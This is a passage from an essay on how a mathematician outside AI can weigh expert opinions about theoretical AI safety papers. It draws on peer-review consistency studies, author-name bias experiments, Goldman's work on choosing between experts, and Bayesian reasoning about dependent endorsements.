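*Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates agreed about beauty, both within and between groups. The study used comparative judgement, in which people choose between pairs of items and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale.

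Both findings could be right. People who would rank two proofs the same way may still give them different marks. Groups can also agree when individuals don't. If 60% of every group prefers one equation to another, the groups agree perfectly, but two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. A reader who consults one expert might therefore have heard a different verdict from another. It may help to ask the expert which of two papers is more useful, rather than how useful one paper is, though Sa and colleagues' result is about beauty and may not hold for usefulness.

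### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. They returned to the data seven years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The results were almost the same:

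| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees considered | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same figure if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | about 50% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

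Some of this disagreement was slight. The 2021 figure falls from 23% to 16% if we ignore cases where a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. When the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of their responses that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. In some of the remaining cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. An outsider could often settle such a case by reading the committees' reasons as well as their decisions.

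The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one shared paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. An expert's opinion that a safety paper is among the best of the year is therefore probably less reliable than an opinion that it is worth publishing.

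A reader who asks only one expert also needs to know how reliable a single opinion is. Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). When scores are corrected for generosity, personal opinion accounts for about half of the remaining variation, so two reviewers' corrected scores for the same paper should have a correlation of about 0.50.

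Cortes and Lawrence considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But averaging cancels out some of the personal opinion, so with three independent reviewers on each committee, their figures imply a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three corresponds to only about 0.29 between individual reviewers' scores. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would make the shared part look larger than it was. In that case, well over half of the variation in individual scores was personal opinion.

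Discussion barely increased agreement between separate committees. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 in the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers.

Two papers from 2026 still rely on these experiments, checking their models against the 2014 and 2021 results. *The Review Lottery* simulates how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* compares ways of redesigning conference review.

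The percentages don't transfer directly to safety papers. A conference reviewer has to judge several papers for a limited number of places, and combine rigour, clarity, originality and significance in one recommendation. An expert who spends a week on one paper and answers a question about model fit may be more reliable. On the other hand, NeurIPS reviewers work in an established field with shared standards, whereas the MIRI reviewers often weren't sure why anyone wanted the results.

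### Do good reviews predict influence?

The 2014 reviewers also answered a question that comes closer to significance, whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the field. The two committees agreed less about this than about overall quality, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.55. Part of the difference may come from the form of the question, because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a score out of ten.

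Cortes and Lawrence then compared the reviews with seven years of citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few very famous papers wouldn't dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, indistinguishable from zero. The answers about impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a clearly written paper makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

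They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between those papers' quality scores and their citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Even so, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The near-zero correlation for accepted papers exaggerates the problem. Acceptance removes most of the low scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when we look only at a narrow range. (Height would be a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players for the same reason.)

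Research on grants shows a similar pattern. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that projects with better review scores tended to have better results, measured by publications, citations and patents. But Lab Manager reports an analysis of the top 20% of NIH grants in which the ranking was a very poor predictor of which projects would be cited most. The analysts thought that reviewers could distinguish the top fifth from the bottom half, but could not make much finer distinctions.

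So an expert's opinion that a safety paper is poor probably deserves more weight than their ranking of several good ones. But citations measure influence on other researchers, not usefulness. Papers still cite Turner's power-seeking theorems, although he now thinks they are irrelevant to the risk from AI. If experts can only weakly predict citations, which appear within a few years and are easy to count, they probably have at least as much trouble predicting whether a theorem will help make AI safe.

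### One manuscript under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. The two ran the experiment with four other economists. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper beforehand, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

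The experiment produced 534 reports. The fairest comparison uses the 313 from reviewers whose invitation named no author, because the name couldn't have influenced their decision to take part:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also answered specific questions more favorably, including whether the data supported the conclusions, even though the data and conclusions were the same in every copy.

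We can't tell from this which reviewers were right. Smith's record is some evidence that his work is good, and a reader who can't fully check a paper may reasonably take it into account. But a favourable review from someone who saw the author's name already includes that reviewer's respect for the author, so a reader who adds their own respect to it counts the same reputation twice.

This was one manuscript at one finance journal, and the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere. But something similar happens in computer science. *Publishing Without Journals* describes a controlled experiment at a 2017 conference, in which reviewers who could see names were more favourable to famous authors and prestigious institutions than reviewers who couldn't. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers have a smaller share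 of the papers at conferences where reviewers can see names, though these conferences may differ from the others in other ways too.

Theoretical safety papers often circulate under their authors' names on forums where the readers know one another, so an expert's opinion of a paper from MIRI or ARC is partly an opinion of the organisation. A reader could remove the names before sending a paper to an expert, but this won't help if the expert recognises the work.

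An author's name also affects who agrees to review a paper. Of those who replied to an invitation, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author were less harsh than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. The few experts who volunteer to read a safety paper by an unknown author may also be more sympathetic than their colleagues.

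### How close should the expert be?

A specialist in agent foundations knows more than other computer scientists about a new paper on tiling agents, but also has more reason to want that research programme to succeed. Two studies of medical research looked at how an expert's closeness to the subject affects their verdict.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They recruited 142 researchers from the school and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, all about diseases of the hormone system. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research, which is close to asking about significance. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from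 an evaluator's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

Experts whose field was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant experts did, and the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. A proposal's rank among the 150 also changed by about 32 places on average when only its closest evaluators did the ranking, instead of the whole group.

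Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more problems. This fits the data, but the study didn't measure how good the proposals really were, so it couldn't show directly that these experts' harsher scores were more accurate.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that experts gave lower scores to the most unusual proposals, those that combined keywords nobody had combined before. They couldn't rule out that such proposals really are worse on average. But if the low scores reflect a bias against novelty, and experts judge AI safety the same way, they will undervalue new research programmes. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which examines peer review at 49 journals, finds no strong connection between novelty and reviewers' recommendations.

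In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied NIH grant committees and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. According to a draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), she had data on almost 100,000 applications. She judged their quality by how often closely related papers were cited that the applicants published soon after the review, before the grant money could have affected them. She could do this even for rejected applications, because NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose.

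Expertise can be separated from bias by comparing how each affects weak and strong applications. If close reviewers are biased in favour of their own area, weak applications' chances of funding rise as much as strong ones'. If close reviewers are better informed, strong applications gain and weak ones lose. Applicants with many close reviewers may also be better scientists, which would confuse the comparison. Li therefore compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were permanent and so had more influence.

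Li found both effects. In the draft, each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But the committees' decisions also followed quality more closely for these applicants. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The advantage is small, and in the published paper she says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

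The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether closeness makes an expert kinder or harsher. Boudreau and colleagues point out that their evaluators worked alone and saw no names, while NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. Citing someone is also a different kind of closeness from working on the same subject, since it may involve knowing and liking the person's work. If that explains the opposite results, a good expert on a safety paper would know its subject well but have no particular attachment to its authors, and such people may be hard to find in a small field.

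An expert's field can also be close to one part of a safety paper and far from another. The professor who reviewed MIRI's paper on delayed feedback was close to its mathematics but had no special knowledge of AI risk. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators were all medical researchers at one institution, so their expertise differed much less than that of a number theorist and somebody who trains neural networks.

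Li's result in favour of insiders also depends on citations, which come largely from others in the same area. Medicine has an outside check, because treatments eventually work or fail. If researchers in agent foundations admire a paper and then cite it, their early verdict will look accurate even if the paper never makes an AI system safer.

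## How should the reader choose whom to trust, and how far?

Suppose a safety theorist tells an outside mathematician that a paper is important, and a professor of machine learning tells them it is irrelevant. To decide who is right from the content alone, the mathematician would need the knowledge of AI that they lacked when they asked. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether someone who stays a novice can have good reasons to believe one expert rather than another, and he considers five kinds of evidence:

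- the arguments the experts give, for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other people's assessments of the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman argues that novices can sometimes work out which expert to trust, but often can't. A later objection is that applying Goldman's criteria well takes expertise. An outside mathematician is better placed than Goldman's novice because they can check part of what each expert says.

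### Goldman's evidence in AI safety theory

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Nearly all of a theoretical safety paper is esoteric to most people. To a mathematician outside AI, the theorem is exoteric, but most claims about trained networks are still esoteric.

Even a novice who can't follow the arguments may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick and polished replies may only show practice at debating. A mathematician can easily give such evidence too much weight. Soares, for example, was right about the coins that defeat the standard forecasting algorithm, and the expert who reviewed MIRI's paper was wrong. It doesn't follow that Soares was right about which research would make AI safer,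 but a reader who has just watched him win an argument may be inclined to believe him about that too. It is better to judge an expert's reliability in mathematics and in AI separately.

Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. This works in probability theory, where people agree on the fundamentals. Theoretical AI safety lacks that agreement, so a theorist's credentials usually come from mathematics, computer science or philosophy and certify competence in those fields.

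Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may mostly sponsor research on promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But we learn little from a favorable report if its source almost never publishes unfavorable ones.

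Many of the people who know most about a safety research programme work on it. Someone who thought it was hopeless would probably never have joined, and someone who came to think so would probably leave, as Matolcsi left ARC. So a reader who asks only current researchers will hear mostly favorable opinions, even if everyone is honest. Critics have interests too. A professor whose students build commercial AI systems may prefer to believe the dangers are exaggerated.

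Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect. It helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Turner's dismissal of his own power-seeking theorems or Christiano's low odds for ARC's most ambitious goals. These admissions are much more informative than praise from a programme's founder.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today can't tell whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows ordinary people that astronomers know something they don't.

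A claim that a theorem will help make AI safe is much harder to check. It may never become clear to everyone whether the claim was true, and if AI turns out well, people will disagree about why. Experts make related predictions that we can check, such as Aaronson's view in 2013 that AI was probably centuries away. But most of these are about how fast AI will progress, and someone could be very good at predicting that without being able to tell a useful theorem from a useless one.

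One success also proves little if the question has only two answers, because a perfect forecaster is only twice as likely to get it right as someone tossing a coin. After ten correct answers in a row the ratio is 1,024 to 1, but hardly anyone has made ten checkable predictions about safety theory. Goldman points out that success is more impressive when there were countless ways to be wrong, as there were for the engineers who first worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. The closest equivalent in this field would be a theorist who correctly predicts that a method will detect some hidden behavior in a real network.

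### Which expert suits which question?

Few experts can answer all four of the questions that a reader may have about a safety paper.

| Question | Whom to ask | What that person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Are the proofs correct? | A mathematician in the relevant area, who may be the reader | Whether the definitions describe anything in AI |
| Are the results new, and was the work hard? | The same mathematician, and a safety theorist who knows the forums | How much either matters for safety |
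| Does the model match AI systems? | Someone who trains systems of that kind | What the authors wanted the model to show |
| Would solving the problem reduce the risk? | Several people who have studied how AI could go wrong, including a critic | Which kind of AI people will build next |

A famous mathematician is a good person to trust on the first two questions if the paper is in their area, but their fame is no reason to trust them on the other two.

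A safety theorist can be useful even to a reader who thinks the theorist's whole approach is mistaken. Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what researchers have concluded from it. Someone can know the answers to the secondary questions thoroughly while being wrong about the main ones. A theorist who has spent years on an approach that won't work may still be the best person to say that somebody tried a paper's idea in 2014, and why they gave up. Much of this history is in forum comments that a mathematician outside the field is unlikely to find.

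The professor of machine learning may know surprisingly little of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI researchers and engineers how familiar they were with ideas from their own field and from AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 replies. These are the percentages who had never heard of an idea, or had heard of it and knew nothing more:

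| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) | 63% | 70% |
| Markov random fields (a standard but specialised topic in machine learning) | 41% | 44% |

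The power-seeking theorems were meant to make the idea of instrumental convergence precise. A researcher who doesn't know that idea can still judge whether a trained network satisfies the theorems' assumptions, but will struggle to judge whether the theorems capture the worry behind them. Not knowing a term doesn't by itself disqualify anyone, since two fifths of these people didn't know about Markov random fields either.

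Field also found that the respondents who worried least about catastrophe were the least familiar with the safety concepts. He suggests that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining those concepts. He may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

The survey is weaker evidence about what safety researchers think, because it sampled very few of them and most came from one fellowship programme, which Field belonged to. Field gives their average agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. All nine averages (1.86, 4.29, 3.57 and so on) are rounded multiples of 1/7, so they probably come from seven people.

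A reader should also be careful about what AI researchers mean when they agree that the risk is real. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that less advanced AI could cause. If so, their concern is not an endorsement of a paper about superintelligence. They also answered before AI systems began to prove major theorems, so fewer of them might now say that artificial general intelligence is far away.

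The mathematician can learn more from a professor like this by asking technical questions they can answer without having read about AI safety, rather than asking whether a paper is significant. For instance, the mathematician can ask about Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, "If two models fit all the training data equally well, would anything in training make the network keep both?"

### Judging outside one's field

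Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for many illnesses, against the judgement of most medical researchers. In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used him as an example of epistemic trespassing. A trespasser is competent in one field and passes judgement in another where they lack the relevant evidence, skills, or both. Trespassers often don't realise they are doing it, because they would need some knowledge of the second field to see what they are missing.

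Ballantyne was particularly interested in questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field. A clear example is the question of how significant a theoretical safety paper is. A mathematician who answers alone lacks evidence about trained networks. An AI researcher may not be able to tell what the theorem assumes, and a safety theorist may never have trained a large model. So almost anybody who judges the whole paper is trespassing in some field, including the reader and the people the reader consults.

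Some mathematicians are open about how close their own work is to AI safety. One professor at Berkeley begins a chapter on the subject by saying that he isn't an expert in the field but is "not that far from it". He now works on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory and geometry, and on the border between mathematics and quantum physics. But his first research projects were on algorithms for medical diagnosis, and he has stayed interested in machine learning. These details are more helpful than a bare disclaimer because we can compare his experience with particular questions. Someone who has turned doctors' decisions into an algorithm has probably learned how much is lost when people formalise a human judgement, which is relevant to many safety papers. That experience is less relevant to what a network with billions of parameters learns.

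People who make judgments outside their own field usually defend doing so by saying that their skills carry over. Sometimes they do, and Jacob Tsimerman has built much of his career on carrying skills between areas. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says that you want to take expertise from one area to another "where it's useful but not yet used". He took tools from his work on the André–Oort conjecture, which connects number theory and geometry, into another area, Hodge theory. In 2018 he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe used them to prove a conjecture that Phillip Griffiths had made in the 1970s.

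Two things protected him from the mistakes people make outside their own field. His collaborator, Bakker, was already more of a geometer, and their result was a proof, so specialists could find any error. A mathematician who moves into AI safety can also find a collaborator, but if they misjudge how well a model fits, nobody will find that mistake by checking a proof, so the collaborator matters more.

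### Endorsing a problem and endorsing a paper

Tsimerman's move from mathematics to safety work at OpenAI is probably the best-known endorsement of AI safety by a mathematician. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, he took leave from the University of Toronto to do that work, then became scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The institute's first US$10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

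Jacob Tsimerman has endorsed AI safety as a problem and a general approach to it, but neither endorsement covers a particular theorem. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he calls AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. He also told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians can help to understand how systems of AI agents behave and to prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways.

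His most substantial publication on the danger, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), isn't about a theorem either. It sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories. Critch and Tsimerman say that every such event falls into at least one category, and that none is inevitable. The paper gives a reader reasons to take the danger seriously, but a list can cover every possibility without showing that any of them is likely, so it doesn't help the reader choose between research programmes.

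Tsimerman says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "we don't have the right ideas yet" to make a safe superintelligence. A reader who trusts him should therefore be more sceptical of any existing paper that claims to have solved the problem.

His endorsement of the problem deserves some weight. He has stopped taking graduate students in mathematics because he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at their own work within two years, and he now spends less time on the research that made him famous. People don't usually do this for a cause they only half believe in. He is also an expert on how good AI is at mathematics. He had tried to solve the geometry problem behind a result OpenAI announced in May 2026, and he called the result "a really impressive piece of work". But that expertise doesn't extend to which mathematical models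 fit trained networks. He also directs an institute that recruits mathematicians, so he has some interest in their finding the subject promising.

An endorsement of a problem should raise a reader's confidence in a paper only so far. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem matters and, independently, a 20% chance that the paper's model fits well enough for the theorem to help with the problem. The chance that the paper is significant is then 10%. If Tsimerman convinces the reader that the problem certainly matters, this rises to 20%, and only evidence about the paper itself can raise it further.

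Readers may have to find more of that evidence themselves. Be Giant reports that the institute, which starts its first full research semester in January 2027, will bypass peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs, because Tsimerman sees the work as a race against AI's progress. That is reasonable if time is short, but it means some papers will arrive without a referee's opinion.

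### Three endorsements or one?

Suppose the reader starts from that 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears that three experts have endorsed the paper. Assume each expert would endorse 80% of significant papers and 20% of the rest. One endorsement then multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, or a probability of 50%. If all three experts studied the paper independently, the odds become 4³/4, or 16 to 1, and the probability is 94%. If only one of them studied it and the others repeated that person's opinion, the probability stays at 50%.

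Goldman gives the general rule. Let H be the hypothesis that the paper is significant, and let X and Y be the events that two experts endorse it. Together, their endorsements multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The second factor is 1 if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The second expert's agreement then adds no evidence, even if they follow the first only 40% of the time.

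In practice the reader seldom knows whether the experts copied one another. Even a small chance of it makes a large difference:

| Chance that the other two only repeated the first | Probability that the paper is significant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

This happens because independent experts rarely all make the same mistake. If each expert has a 20% chance of endorsing an insignificant paper, three who judge it independently will all endorse it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but three will endorse it 20% of the time if two of them copy the third. So when an insignificant paper does get three endorsements, copying is often the explanation, even if it is fairly uncommon among experts.

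The same reasoning can favor a minority. Suppose two experts studied a paper independently and endorsed it, while three others dismissed it, though only one of them had read it. The three dismissals then count as one. If each endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 and each dismissal divides them by 4, the probability rises from 20% to 50%. A reader who counted all five opinions as independent would put it at about 6%.

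Experts can also depend on each other without discussing the paper. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for two people in the same field to have been influenced by a third. That is hard to avoid in a field as small as theoretical AI safety. Critch and Tsimerman wrote a paper together, so if both recommended the same work, it would be worth asking whether each of them had read it. Goldman allows that a second opinion can still add real evidence when someone starts from a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague missed and answers them.

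Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's treatment of followers isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Followers can matter when the reader isn't sure how good the leading expert is. Suppose this expert is equally likely to be as good as those in the example or to be useless, endorsing half of all papers regardless of merit. Their endorsement alone would raise the probability from 20% to only 32%. If the reader becomes 90% sure that the expert is good because several careful people rely on them, the figure rises to 46%. But followers who haven't read the paper can't raise it past 50%, the figure for a single expert who is certainly good.

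A factor of 4 is probably too high for an opinion about significance, because conference reviewers agreed only weakly about which papers would have a major impact. With a factor of 2, one endorsement raises the probability from 20% to 33%, and three independent ones raise it to 67%. A reader who trusted experts this much would have good reason to spend a month on the paper, but perhaps not to change careers.

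### Questions for an endorser

All these calculations depend on things that a bare verdict leaves out, such as who read what and which question they were answering. Most of them are easy to ask about:

- "Which parts did you check yourself, and whose word did you take for the rest?" An expert may have checked only the mathematics, which the reader could have done without help.
- "How did you hear about the paper, and do you know anyone who read it and wasn't impressed?" The answer may reveal that two endorsements have the same origin, or lead to a critic.
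- "What is the best objection you thought of, and how would you answer it?" Somebody who is repeating a colleague's opinion will find this difficult.
- "Which assumption is furthest from the systems people train today, and what is left of the result without it?" This gets an opinion about fit in a form that a mathematician can follow up.
- "If the theorem is right, what should somebody who builds AI systems do differently?" An expert who can't say may be endorsing the problem or admiring the proof.
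- "What have you tried here that failed?" Peter Sarnak, who supervised Tsimerman's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that to solve a problem you have to understand where the difficulties are, and that you learn this best by failing. Someone who has never been stuck on the problem may not know where it is hard.
- "Which result in this area did you once think was important and now don't?" Turner could give a very good answer. An expert who has never changed their mind either has excellent judgement or hasn't been checking it.

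Another useful question is "When would you change your mind?", which Tsimerman once asked Sarnak. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that AI systems had begun to solve olympiad problems, and Sarnak had remarked that this was more informative about the competitions than about the machines. Tsimerman asked the question after first asking Sarnak what an AI would have to do before he took it seriously.

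Sarnak has proposed testing an AI system by giving it the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and asking whether it is true. The conjecture bounds the coefficients of a certain power series, and Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using extensive modern geometry. Sarnak predicts that the system will fail, and says that if he is wrong, the impact on mathematics will be dramatic. The test shows that his doubts are about what AI can do without existing theory to build on. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't refute him, because the AI agents that found it built on a strategy that human mathematicians had developed. Someone who had heard only that Sarnak was unimpressed by AI might have thought that the proof refuted him.

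An expert who endorses a safety paper can say specifically what would make them give up on its approach. For example, they might give up if nobody had extended the theorem from random networks to trained ones within three years, or if a particular assumption failed in an experiment that somebody could run now. The reader can write the answer down and check it later, which would also start a track record for the expert.

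## Is argument or endorsement the better route to agreement?

An expert who says what would change their mind has given the reader part of an argument, and the reader might eventually get the rest by asking more questions. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that once we have the whole argument, the standing of whoever gave it hardly matters. This is nearly true of proofs, but much less true of claims about whether a model fits real AI systems, because an outside mathematician can seldom get the whole argument for those.

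### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If we know nothing else, we should believe the geologist. But if both then make equally good technical cases in full, and we can follow the reasoning and check the references, the geologist has at most a small advantage left. By contrast, if one person has given a good argument and another a bad one, we don't start to believe them equally when we learn that they have the same credentials.

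He explained this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time, and otherwise the pavement is dry. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night makes no difference, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In Yudkowsky's picture, the truth of a claim affects which arguments exist for it, and the arguments affect what experts believe. Let H be the claim, A the argument and E the expert's belief. Then H and E are independent once we know A:

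P(H | A and E) = P(H | A).

The argument then screens off the expert's opinion.

The equation holds only if the argument the reader has seen is the only link between the truth and the expert's belief. Yudkowsky conceded that this is never quite the case, because a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and because some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, who wrote a standard book on the subject, than if he made it himself. But he also wrote that "algebra trumps authority", and he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

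Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will come to believe its conclusion just by considering the steps, whoever wrote them. He contrasts such proofs with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime using smaller numbers chosen at random. If the large number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the smaller ones will show this, so it passes k trials with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, or less than one in a trillion for 20 trials. Mathematicians don't accept the test as a proof, even though the long published proofs they do accept are far more likely to contain a mistake.

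Easwaran's explanation is that a reader of the test has to trust that the author chose the trial numbers at random. For example, 3,215,031,751 passes the test with 2, 3, 5 and 7, although it is not prime (it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351). An author who picked those four on purpose could mislead readers with a calculation that contains no errors. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that Easwaran's definition of transferability is unsuitable and that randomised arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. A reader can repeat the test with their own random numbers.

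Repeating an experiment on large neural networks is much harder. Suppose the invented paper about retraining had reported that retraining shrank the distance between two systems' values in all 40 trials. The people who ran the trials would have strong evidence. Everyone else would have to trust that there weren't another 60 trials that the paper left out. An outside mathematician can check the theorem in such a paper, but usually can't check the evidence that its model fits.

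Even pure mathematicians rely on trust when they leave their own area. Easwaran describes a topologist who reduces a problem to an algebraic one and then takes the algebraists' word for the answer. He also notes that someone may be very good at recognising proofs and bad at making conjectures, or the reverse, so a specialist who knows a colleague's record wouldn't simply adopt all their opinions.

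### The case for deferring

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that trust of this kind was unavoidable and often wise. According to Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), Hardwig often observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. He could imagine gathering it for some of them, but the world is too large and life too short to do so for all. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argued that if you have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, then you have good reasons for it too, even if you could never understand the expert's. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs, so it is sometimes more rational to let others do the thinking. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all its evidence.

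Hardwig's principle of deferring to experts applies to an outside mathematician's opinions about trained networks. After a month of reading, the mathematician might still be making a mistake that someone who trains networks could have corrected in five minutes. But the principle is less useful when experts disagree, as they do about the significance of most theoretical safety papers. Hardwig also called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, but Goldman objected that novices have some evidence about which experts to believe.

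Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) gives a different reason to be wary of arguments. A friend had complained that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument, but Alexander came to think this skill would be a disaster for most people. As a young man, he had read a book of fringe ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians, who contradicted the first, convinced him just as easily. He concluded that in this subject feeling convinced was no guide to the truth, and that he should accept the experts' view.

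Suppose a reader would find the case for a paper convincing for 70% of significant papers and 40% of the others. Being convinced then multiplies the odds that the paper is significant by a likelihood ratio of 70/40, or 1.75. If both figures were 60%, the ratio would be 1, and the reader would learn nothing about the paper's significance from being convinced.

An advocate who chooses which argument to present can bring the ratio close to 1 even for the better reader. Suppose the advocate has five independent arguments, tries them out on similar readers, and shows this reader only one that convinced them. For a significant paper, the chance that at least one of the five is convincing is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. For an insignificant one, it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The ratio is only 1.08, so a reader who started at 20% should move to 21%.

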